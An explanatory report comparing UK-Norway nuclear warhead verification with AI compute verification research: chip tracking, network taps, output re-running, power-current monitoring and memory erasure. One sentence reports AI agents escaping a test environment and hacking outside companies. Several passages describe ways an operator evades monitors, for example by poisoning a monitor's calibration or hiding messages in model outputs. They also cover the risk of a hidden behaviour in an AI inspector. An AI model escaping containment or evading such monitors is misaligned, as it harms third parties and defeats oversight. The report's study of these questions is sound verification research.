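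On the first day the Norwegians asked for floor plans, a satellite fix on the site's position and a look at all ten bombs. The hosts refused the plans and the satellite fix. They also would not say how the container was built, so the Norwegians could not judge whether a seal would hold or how much radiation the walls would absorb. Safety rules for explosives limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes. The Norwegians thought this meant 75 minutes in the room with the container, but the British meant 75 minutes in the building, and changing into protective clothing took up much of that time.

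The Norwegians saw the container and completed the tasks set for the visit, but left with little confidence in what they had found. The year before, the British inspectors had reported high confidence in the chain of custody, although both governments acknowledged "obvious weaknesses" in that exercise's procedures. The inspectors' confidence may have depended on how friendly their hosts were as well as on the evidence. The exercises do not separate the two effects, because the unfriendly hosts of 2010 also gave inspectors much less information.

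The partners took up this question with King's College London, whose researchers distinguished confidence, a judgement based on evidence, from trust, a positive expectation of someone's motives. From 2013 they ran exercises in which students played inspectors and hosts, varying the technical information and human factors to see how the inspectors' assessments changed. A verification system has to work even when the two sides distrust each other, and Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) warns that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust for confidence in the process.

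### From gamma rays to a green light

The barrier used in 2009 only had to detect cobalt-60. Over the next few years the partners developed it to test whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in an object exceeded an agreed threshold. Weapon designers want little plutonium-240, because its stray neutrons can start the chain reaction too early. Fuel in power reactors normally stays there for years and builds up much more of it, so a high ratio suggests that the plutonium was made for weapons.

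When a plutonium atom decays, it occasionally emits a gamma ray whose energy is characteristic of the isotope. Plutonium-239 emits some gamma rays at about 646 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and plutonium-240 emits some at about 642 keV. The barrier's detector is a germanium crystal. A gamma ray that stops in the crystal frees an electric charge in proportion to its energy. The electronics measure the charge and add one to the count for that energy. Over time, the counts form a graph with a peak at each characteristic energy.

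The two peaks are less than 4 keV apart. A germanium detector can separate them, but a cheaper sodium iodide detector would spread each one over about 45 keV and merge them. Even with germanium, the plutonium-240 peak overlaps with a gamma ray from americium-241, which accumulates as plutonium ages and is within about 1 keV of the peak. The software therefore has to fit curves to the graph to work out how much each isotope contributed.

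A gram of plutonium-239 emits about 340 of its 646 keV gamma rays a second, and a gram of plutonium-240 emits about 1,040 of its 642 keV ones. The ratio of the two isotopes by mass is therefore

ratio = (counts at 646 keV / counts at 642 keV) × (1,040 / 340)

The last term is about 3.06. The container's walls hardly affect the result, because they absorb gamma rays of such similar energies almost equally. The inspectors can therefore get the ratio without knowing the walls' thickness, which a host like Torland would not tell them.

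The two governments did not publish a threshold in their 2015 report. A common definition of weapons-grade plutonium allows up to 7 percent plutonium-240. If the rest is plutonium-239, the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 must be at least 93 / 7, or about 13.3. The following table uses invented counts to show how the test would work with that threshold.

| Object | Counts at 646 keV | Counts at 642 keV | Ratio | Light |
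|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons plutonium | 50,000 | 10,000 | 15.3 | Green |
| Plutonium just below weapons grade | 40,000 | 10,000 | 12.2 | Red |
| Plutonium from a power reactor | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2.4 | Red |

The detector needs time to collect that many counts. Radioactive decay is random, and a count of N typically varies by about √N. If the hosts stopped the first measurement at 500 and 100 counts, the ratio would still average 15.3, but with an uncertainty of about 1.7. Roughly one run in eight would fall below 13.3 and show a red light for genuine weapons plutonium. With 50,000 and 10,000 counts, the uncertainty would be less than 0.2 and false alarms would almost never happen. Background radiation increases the uncertainty somewhat in both cases.

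In autumn 2012 the partners tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, present. The samples each weighed hundreds of grams and varied in isotope ratio. The partners then improved the calculation and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised reference samples. By 2015 the barrier could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The partners described it as a research tool and thought using it in a real inspection would still be difficult.

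### How each side can trust the box

A host will worry that the box might store or transmit secret data, while inspectors will worry that the host has rigged it to show green no matter what is in the container. Plant considers this mutual distrust a harder problem than detecting the plutonium. He notes that New START, the US-Russian treaty that limited long-range weapons until February 2026, used only fairly crude radiation detectors, and only to confirm that an object was not radioactive.

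The British and Norwegian solution was to design the box together, including its software. They used ordinary commercial components because these are easy to inspect and replace. The box's only output is its lights, and it erases its data as soon as it has shown the result.

The box is also made of modules, so inspectors can ask the host to swap any of them and then take the removed ones away for testing. Suppose the host supplies ten copies of a module, and the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home. If the host rigged one copy, it escapes discovery only if the inspectors picked it for the measurement, a one-in-ten chance. If the host rigged two or more, the inspectors will have at least one of them. They cannot examine the data-processing module after the measurement, because it has handled secret information, so they depend on this kind of sampling.

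Sampling works only if nobody can switch the parts afterwards. In the 2010 exercise the Norwegians chose two sets of seals at random, kept one set to cut open and test, and put the other in a clear bag that was supposed to stay in view of both sides. Both teams lost sight of the seals before the hosts attached them to the container.

Software is harder to check than a seal. The partners wrote the program twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. Ada is easier for a person to read, but an inspector would also have to trust the compiler, the separate program that translates it into instructions for the processor. Assembly code is much closer to those instructions.

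The partners put the full design, the code and their test data online, and other researchers looked for faults. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, reanalysed data from the project's plutonium samples. They found some discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks, and thought the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also studied whether a cheat could spoil the result by adding other radioactive sources. Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021), in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, tried the method on used reactor fuel. The results mostly agreed with those of an established analysis program, though the many other radioactive substances in the fuel caused some differences. Several of these critics worked for the Norwegian bodies that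 had helped to create the barrier, so the project had produced people who could find its mistakes.

### Is it a warhead at all?

Even when the information barrier works perfectly, a green light confirms only that the container holds weapons-grade plutonium. The host could have put a spare lump of it there and kept the warhead. The British and Norwegian partners called this the initialization problem. A good chain of custody can make inspectors fairly sure that what leaves the plant is what entered it, but they also need to know that a real warhead entered it. The partners concluded in 2010 that their barrier could only ever show that an object was consistent with a nuclear weapon.

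Testing more attributes would make cheating harder. To pass a mass test as well, a host would have to give up several kilograms of weapons plutonium for each fake. But inspectors can test only what the host has declared, and Torland had not declared the mass of plutonium in an Odin bomb, so the barrier could not include a mass threshold. Torland also provided censored documents on the bomb's history, which the partners thought had limited value unless inspectors could link them to measurements. Field Test 34 had run into the same trade-off between confidence and disclosure forty years earlier.

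The template method avoids much of this, because inspectors can show that one object matches another without knowing what a warhead contains. They still need one warhead that they believe is real. They might, for example, pick it at random from missiles on duty, since a state would be foolish to deploy fakes.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory are developing a method that could serve for such comparisons. They fire neutrons through the object and record which ones get through. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies. Slower neutrons have less energy, so the researchers can work out a neutron's energy from the time it takes to reach the detector. A neutron of 1 electronvolt covers two metres in about 145 microseconds, while one of 4 electronvolts takes half as long. A shortage of neutrons at a particular arrival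 time shows that the object contains a particular isotope. The method also works for uranium, whose own gamma rays are weak and easy to shield.

Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System*, measured uranium and plutonium samples with portable equipment. Within two hours of data collection, they could see each material's absorption pattern. Their estimates were within 5 percent of the known value for uranium enrichment and within 6 percent for the plutonium isotopes.

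Such a detailed record would tell an inspector too much about a real warhead. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-of-concept circuit that avoids this problem. Built from separate analog components, it counts neutrons only in a few chosen energy ranges and never records the rest. Because the circuit runs no program, the two sides would not have to argue about compilers, although they would still have to check the components.

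### The Quad and the Partnership

In 2015 Britain brought Norway, Sweden and the United States together in what became the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. In October 2017 the four countries held a two-week exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a British air base that had once stored nuclear bombs. According to Plant, the United States had never before done verification research with states without nuclear weapons.

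The organisers used the old storage buildings, realistic handling procedures, and casings and containers from the WE177, a bomb Britain retired in 1998. They also had the inspectors monitor the withdrawal of warheads from deployment, a more likely scenario than dismantlement, which would probably come late in any disarmament process. A Swedish participant told Plant of learning more in those two weeks than in any other two. The four governments published no detailed report, however, and Plant doubted that they would pay to repeat the exercise, as they had intended.

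A much larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, first met in March 2015. The United States set it up with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and more than 25 countries have taken part, most of them without nuclear weapons. In the first phase, to 2017, members studied the dismantling of a single warhead. They divided its path from deployment to the disposal of its material into 14 steps, an approach that Plant traces largely to a British idea. In the second phase, to 2019, they took up the harder questions of verifying a state's total stockpile and its reductions. A third phase, with more practical exercises, began in 2020.

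France and Germany ran two exercises connected with the Partnership, both called NuDiVe, at Germany's Jülich research centre in 2019 and 2022. Inspectors from several countries monitored a mock dismantling in which radioactive sources stood in for the warhead's material. The organisers concluded that a multinational team could keep track of the material without seeing the weapon. Like the Norwegian exercises, NuDiVe tested the chain of custody on the assumption that the first container held a genuine warhead.

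### Preparing for disarmament or performing it

In June 2007 the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said she wanted her country to be a "disarmament laboratory". Three months earlier Parliament had voted to keep nuclear weapons and begin work on new submarines to carry them, and more than a quarter of the governing Labour Party's MPs had rebelled. Plant, who had presented the information barrier to the Partnership in 2016, asked whether Britain had become a laboratory for disarmament or only for the diplomacy of disarmament.

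He argued that verification research gave Labour leaders something to show opponents of nuclear weapons within their party. He thought this was an important part of the motive, though he believed ministers also sincerely wanted to contribute to disarmament. The research later became useful abroad, because Britain had cut its arsenal close to the minimum it thought it needed and could offer other NPT members research in place of further cuts.

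Plant's best evidence is what the government avoided. It had never let anyone verify the reductions it had already made. It was comfortable discussing warhead dismantlement, which nobody expected soon, but less comfortable when an exercise began to resemble a real commitment. The Quad at first promised a "model verification protocol", draft rules that a treaty might use, but by 2018 it was promising only "model verification strategies".

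The budget was also small. Plant estimated it at £2 million to £3 million a year and called this less than 0.01 percent of what Britain spent on nuclear weapons. By his own figures, the share was higher, though still only 0.05 to 0.08 percent, because the weapons programme was to cost over £40 billion in ten years, or about £4 billion a year. The United States was giving about $5 million a year to university groups alone, while Britain had funded no independent academic research on the technical side. Plant argued that without such funding, few people could make a career of the subject.

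He proposed that Britain could show it was serious by explaining which future treaties the research was meant to serve, and by planning new warhead factories so that inspectors could one day work in them. Planning the factories this way would cost money and constrain the weapons programme, which makes it a better test of intentions than another exercise. In 2021 the government instead raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, abandoning a plan to cut it to 180. The decision left the researchers even further from a treaty that could use their methods, though it does not prove that the research was for show, since the security situation had changed.

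The participants had already defended their work on different grounds, saying it prepared countries without nuclear weapons to take part in disarmament. In December 2011 Britain and Norway discussed their findings in London with 12 such countries and the United States. The student exercises brought in universities from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, counted eight of them. Norwegian participants told Plant that the 2010 exercise had convinced them that Britain's security concerns were genuine. The British said that the Norwegians had challenged long-held British opinions.

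Plant accepted much of this. When the collaboration started, people worried that any contact between British weapon scientists and Norwegians might break the NPT, but by 2019 such contact seemed normal. He considered this change, rather than any technical result, the Initiative's main early success. His charge and the participants' defence can both be true, because a government can pay for research mainly to look cooperative and still train people who will be useful later. Plant therefore advised the Nordic countries to keep working with Britain but to make their participation depend on steps like the ones he proposed.

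The seismologists who began meeting in Geneva in 1976 also worked for governments that had no plans for a treaty, and they had a monitoring system running when negotiations opened. Warhead researchers have much less to offer a negotiator. Reistad, whose institute had been a partner from the start, wrote in 2016 that the area was still "scientifically unexplored". He thought most countries had relevant expertise but few had set up laboratories or test facilities to use it.

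## AI verification research since 2020: methods, people and money

AI verification means checking, rather than trusting, claims about how someone develops or runs AI systems. The field is much younger than warhead verification. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an article by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, it began in 2020, a month before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. Researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks called on experts in computer security, hardware and cryptography to help make developers' claims checkable.

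Amodo gives three examples of claims that an agreement might require companies or governments to prove:

- A cluster of computers does only inference, which means running finished models, and trains no new ones.
- The model that a company is running, for instance to do its own AI research, is one that has passed agreed tests.
- A training run uses agreed code and data.

To check the first claim, inspectors have to tell two kinds of activity apart. For the second, they have to link a model's answers to one set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. For the third, they have to follow the training.

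### Why researchers concentrate on computing power

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but computing power comes from chips, which inspectors can count, seal and measure. Harack, Trager and colleagues made this argument in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin School, July 2025), adding that specialised AI chips far outperform other hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart recommended tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

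Computing power is an imperfect basis for verifying limits on AI. If training becomes ten times more efficient, a developer can stay under a fixed limit and still produce a model that would once have needed ten times the computing power. Chips also do ordinary commercial work, so counting them shows little about how they are used. Unlike warhead inspectors, who want to identify an object, data centre inspectors would want to know what the chips had been doing for months.

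In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work was what the operator said it was, and that nobody did undeclared work, either on known chips or in hidden data centres. The researchers also caution that a limit on computing may not reduce the danger it was meant to address, even if everyone can verify it.

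### Re-running a sample of the work

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a network tap for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The tap copies the signals passing through a cable and turns each message into a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the message but does not reveal its contents. The inspectors keep only the hashes. Later they pick some at random, and the operator must supply the original data to a secure computer. That computer checks the data against the hashes, runs the declared model on the recorded inputs and reports to the inspectors only whether the results match the recorded outputs.

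The operator will worry that the tap also sends secrets to the inspectors, so the design includes an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart worked, takes the same approach. One reason to avoid trusting the other side's processors is the record of warhead research. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya writes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying and failing to build electronics that both sides could trust. That is harsh on the British-Norwegian information barrier, which worked in the laboratory, but no treaty has used such a barrier. Another reason is that an attacker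 can sabotage a chip merely by changing the distribution of impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

Inspectors need to re-run only a small part of the work. If a fraction f of the jobs is illicit and they re-run n jobs chosen at random, each choice misses with probability 1 − f. The chance of at least one catch is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

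If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record. The table shows how many checks give a 95 percent chance.

| Illicit share of the work | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of records inspectors need to re-run hardly depends on the size of the cluster. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator secretly uses 1 percent of that time for training. If each record covers one chip-hour, inspectors who re-run 299 records chosen at random have a 95 percent chance of finding a false one, and they repeat only about 0.004 percent of the work.

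The formula assumes that operators cannot predict the inspectors' choices or change a record afterwards, which is why the tap takes the hashes first. It also assumes that re-running a false record always exposes it, and that every illicit job leaves a record. An operator could break the last assumption by declaring that chips were idle, or that honest work took longer than it did, and using the hidden time for training. To detect this, inspectors would need to estimate how much computing the declared work required and compare that with what the chips could have done.

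Re-running a model also doesn't always give the same answer. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies with how many requests a chip is handling. In one experiment, a model given the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to choose the most likely word every time.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to tolerate this noise. A language model gives every possible next token, a word or part of a word, a score. Many systems then add random noise to the scores and choose the token with the highest total:

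total = score + T × noise

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so inspectors who know the seed can reproduce the noise. As an invented example, suppose T is 1, so each word's total is its score plus its noise. If "cat" scores 5.0 with noise of 0.2 and "dog" scores 4.6 with noise of 0.7, the totals are 5.2 and 5.3, and the model writes "dog". If the operator recorded "cat", its total is 0.1 below the highest, a gap that rounding differences might occasionally explain. If the operator recorded a word with a total of 2.0, the gap is 3.3, and many gaps that large suggest that the operator used a different model or different settings.

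In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the researchers could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits, a common way to save money. The near-exact match also leaves an operator little room to hide messages in a model's answers. But the method was less sensitive when the inspectors and the operator used different types of chip, because honest results then varied more. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that inspectors can reproduce outputs exactly on NVIDIA chips without slowing the operator down. The operator must record details such as the chip type and sometimes the number of requests handled together, and must avoid one class of operations.

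Inspectors can check training in a similar way. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The system first uses hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the saved intermediate results. It then repeats a chosen block of the calculation, covering a few layers and training steps, in a protected part of a processor. A match confirms that the operator ran that block as recorded. It doesn't show that the data were harmless, and Baker and colleagues list tests for deceptive code and data among the unsolved problems.

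Zero-knowledge proofs could make re-running unnecessary, because they let an operator prove that a calculation was correct without showing the data. Producing them has been very slow, however. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one system needed 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for a single step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prepare and 18 days to prove. Newer systems are faster, and MIRI treats these proofs as a second option in case they mature.

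A tap at the edge of a data centre can make it hard to send out the results of hidden training, but it can't detect the training itself. An operator might encode the results in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their headers, so the design by Cankaya and colleagues rewrites both. The design assumes that someone also watches the building, since an employee could walk out with a drive. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that such taps would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data centre. Taps on the cables between the chips could capture the training itself, but they have to handle far more traffic.

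### Power readings

Chips draw current in patterns that depend on the work they are doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200, an advanced AI chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Software trained on these recordings distinguished AI training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in the recordings it was trained on.

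Training is recognisable mainly because the chip updates the model's weights after each batch of data. During the update, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory and draws less power. Inference has no such dip. The researchers then tried to disguise training in four ways, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 percent. Software trained on three of the disguises recognised the fourth at least 99 percent of the time, except when the fourth was the one that adjusted only a small set of added weights and scattered the updates among ordinary inference. Detection of that disguise fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief power dip raised it to at least 98 percent.

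A government planning to cheat would have longer to find a good disguise, so researchers have also looked for a method that doesn't require examples of cheating. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published on 24 November 2026, Kimpson recorded a chip's declared work (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle) and used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among declared inference, and the monitor detected them all, with a median delay of three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but one every 8.8 hours on each of 10,000 chips would give inspectors more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

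An operator can attack the method by running training while inspectors make the reference recordings. Kimpson's monitor scores how unusual each five-second stretch is and sets its alarm level so that 5 percent of the calibration recordings score above it. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training (90 seconds) to the 340 calibration recordings, which made up just over 5 percent of the new total (18 of 358). The alarm level rose into the range of scores that training produces, and the monitor no longer caught training that ran alongside inference as a second process.

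Inspectors would not easily notice the sabotage. The monitor raised no alarms during declared work and still flagged more than 99 percent of openly run training, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working. Leaving a declared activity out of the recordings was a more obvious mistake. Without recordings of an idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.

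Both studies used the same kind of probe on a single H200. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, while the models in the other study had between 4 billion and 21 billion. Neither study tested an operator who knew about the detector and adapted to it. External probes still have an advantage over the chip's own power readings, because the operator controls the software that reports those readings and could replay old ones.

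### Memory wipes and secure chips

A training run accumulates results in a computer's memory, so an operator who trains in secret has to store them somewhere for weeks. Mauricio Baker of RAND has proposed proofs of memory erasure to prevent this, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research workshop. In a simple version, the inspector sends a machine enough random data to fill its memory, then asks questions that the machine can answer promptly only if it still holds all the data. Random data can't be compressed, so the machine has no room for anything else. The operator then reloads only the declared model.

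An operator could defeat this method by hiding extra memory or getting the answers from another machine. Inspectors therefore need to have a complete list of the hardware, cut its other connections and time its answers. Wiping real equipment is also slow. A first test by Amodo reportedly took about 24 hours for one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. One suggested remedy is to keep storage drives out of the racks that run inference.

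Many chips already have features that could support verification, such as remote attestation. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key stored in the hardware. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer can then confirm that the expected code and model are running. According to Baker and colleagues, these features could reveal more about how a chip is used than any other method.

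Anyone who extracts the secret key can sign false statements. A government that owns the data centre has plenty of time and physical access to try, and current chips offer limited protection against skilled physical attacks. The other government must also trust the manufacturer, which is hard if the manufacturer is based in a rival country. The AViD summary says that today's versions are generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

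Another option is to attach a separate secure processor to each chip and put both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Researchers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

They also proposed a method that relies on physical connections instead of trusted electronics. Inspectors would let each group of 128 chips exchange data quickly within the group but restrict it to a slow link to everything else, fast enough for text. To train a large model together, many groups would have to exchange updates to its weights. For 100 billion weights stored in two bytes each, an uncompressed update takes 200 gigabytes, while an answer of 1,000 tokens takes a few kilobytes. An operator could try to get around the limit by compressing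 the updates or exchanging them less often, and researchers keep improving both techniques.

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence

Human methods need less preparation. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors could enter data centres, count the chips and install cameras almost immediately, and that generous access can often make up for immature technology. Baker and colleagues add national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. A large secret training project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

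It's hard to say how often these methods would succeed. The chance that someone reveals a violation depends on how many people know about it, how loyal they are and what their government would do to them. Interviewees can lie. Evidence from spies is difficult for other countries to check, as it was when American officials accused Russia over the Kara Sea tremor of 1997. But human sources and chip tracking are among the few ways to find an undeclared data centre, since a tap or a power probe works only where inspectors have installed it.

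An AI system might one day do part of an inspector's job. It would read the operator's secret files, report only whether the agreement had been broken, and then lose its memory of them. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not built a hidden behaviour into the system or planted text in the files to mislead it.

### How ready the methods are

The three surveys of 2024 and 2025 agree that verification looks possible and that most of the technology isn't ready.

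| Survey | What could work soon | What needs more research |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Many agreements, given strong political will and physical access | The "vast majority" of methods, which need years of work |
| Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Methods based on chips, taps and sensors, which a cheat could probably get around |
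| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Agreements to pool resources, and with political limits to share chips or knowledge | Rules on computing in data centres, which states could verify after five years of serious effort |

These are expert judgments based on published work, interviews and analysis, not on tests of a complete system. The surveys are also not fully independent. Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage both co-wrote the Oxford report, and Brundage also co-wrote the RAND paper. The Oxford report did make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, though, such as that developers will be able to train models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. It expected agreements on AI-enabled weapons to be verifiable only to a limited extent, even after five years.

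In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, judged that power metering, secure chips, re-running samples and AI inspectors were all still immature.

### The Amodo and Lucid test racks

Two firms are trying to combine the methods into working systems. Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps and the DiFR method on a rack of H200 chips. Its article on the pilot gives no results. Both power studies used an H200 that Amodo hosts for outside researchers.

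The start-up Lucid Computing is installing its system at a government-funded research institute in Europe that runs live work for domestic users. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each, meant to support claims about where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. A small separate computer will check the servers' firmware before they start and sign their power readings. Other devices will limit network traffic, and software will compare this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs.

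The institute will attack the system using a test plan it writes itself, which Lucid can't review in advance. It will try to replace firmware, forge attestations, fake power readings, hide network traffic and physically tamper with the machines. Both sides agreed to publish the results even if the system fails, which should make the findings more credible than a company's own tests. The project is to last 18 months, and Lucid's article reports no test results yet.

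One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power readings to within 10 percent. If inspectors relied on that estimate alone, an operator with 10,000 chips might hide the work of up to 1,000 of them. Other checks would reduce that number, and the test should help show by how much. Lucid says its 16 chips are "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to extend such a system to 100,000.

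Lucid also cites Amodo's progress report on the field. The report rated the algorithms as well advanced, but rated the security of the computers that re-run samples, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Tests in which attackers try to defeat re-running had not started.

### Who does the research and who pays

IFP estimates that, even by optimistic measures, "barely 50 people" worldwide work on technical AI verification. On 17 May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the AViD workshop, which two American non-profits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, held alongside a computer security conference. Attendance could exceed IFP's estimate because many of the participants worked on neighbouring subjects such as cryptography and tamper detection.

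Overlapping authorship also suggests that the field is small. Gabriel Kulp co-wrote both the RAND survey and the first of the power studies, and Luke Marks co-wrote both the DiFR paper and the network-tap design. RAND, MIRI and Oxford employ policy researchers, and Amodo and Lucid employ engineers. University groups at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Illinois, Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Birmingham presented or discussed work at the workshop. One DiFR author worked at Anthropic, which has promised to build a prototype that can link a model's output to its weights. AI companies have a commercial reason to develop this technology, since it would help them detect tampering by their own staff.

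Many of the researchers came through MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Four of the DiFR paper's six authors listed it as an affiliation, as did Kimpson. Fellowships are a good way to bring people into a subject, but they don't offer a career. There were at least some jobs to move on to in May 2026, when Amodo, Lucid and RAND were all hiring people to build prototypes.

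Charities support much of the visible activity. The workshop's organisers offered quick research grants, and Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker, ran an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organisations in the field. IFP offered $10,000 for each successful policy proposal, plus help finding the money and team to carry it out. Building hardware costs much more. IFP estimates that one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a complete rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes tens of millions.

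Governments have contributed too. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned a 2025 report on flexHEGs, and public money pays for the European institute that hosts Lucid's servers. In 2015 DARPA had a programme on detecting tampering from the physical emissions of electronic devices, for computer security rather than treaties. Gargiulo and Kulp cite it as a precursor of their work.

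Larger public programmes on AI mostly address other questions. DARPA (2026) describes its AI Forge programme as a way to build a lasting research community. The programme gives university researchers access to the computing power and models they need to study advanced AI, and involves the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control (preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and robustness against deliberate attacks. Progress on these could help to build a trustworthy AI inspector. But a government would still need taps, sensors and inspections to find out whether another country's data centre was secretly training a model. AI Forge was not set up to develop these, and IFP has called for a separate DARPA programme on them.

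## Proposals for an AI programme modelled on VELA, and whether the comparison holds

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems largely carry out themselves. Those tools would include verification methods. The signatories weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. They argued that the world may one day need more time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone, and that nobody has the means to slow everyone at once.

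The blogger thezvi reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and listed prominent signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter. By a rough count on the first evening, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The request therefore reflected company policy as well as employees' worries. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,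 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who said the companies wanted the government to verify any slowdown and hold them all to the same rules at the same time.

### The Institute for Progress plan

In August 2026 IFP answered the letter with 23 recommendations. It proposed defining "pacing" as setting thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would move staff and chips to safety work or to putting existing models to use. IFP thought governments wanting a reliable international agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres. Its verification proposals aim at less drastic methods, and most of them have a rough counterpart in VELA.

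| Proposal | What it would do | Nearest equivalent in VELA |
|---|---|---|
| A consortium (AIVEC), which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead with industry | Set goals and deadlines, award grants, advise diplomats | ARPA's management of the programme |
| Hardware testbeds | Let teams build, tamper with and break prototypes on real AI chips | Prototype stations and test explosions |
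| Small prizes | Pay whoever solves a well-defined problem, such as recognising a chip's work from its power use | None |
| A "grand challenge" | Give teams small clusters and mock agreements, then reward both undetected cheating and proof that another team cheated | The STERLING cavity test, loosely |
| A verifiable data centre | Join the parts into a working pilot that intelligence agencies try to defeat | Full-scale arrays such as LASA |
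| DARPA and National Science Foundation programmes | Build complete prototypes and fund the underlying science | ARPA's contracts and university grants |
| Monitoring by intelligence agencies | Look for data centres that a rival has not declared | AFTAC's secret network |

IFP considered letting charities run the consortium alone. It preferred government involvement because officials could bring rival companies together, knew which claims would need checking under a treaty, and would give the technology credibility.

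The DARPA programme would follow the precedent of VELA, which IFP describes as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty. VELA Uniform began before that treaty and studied underground explosions, which the treaty allowed. This history supports funding research before a treaty exists better than IFP's account does, but it is also a warning, because the treaty that would ban those explosions is still not in force. Amodo, which builds verification equipment and has an interest in the funding, also cites VELA as an inspiration, along with the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment.

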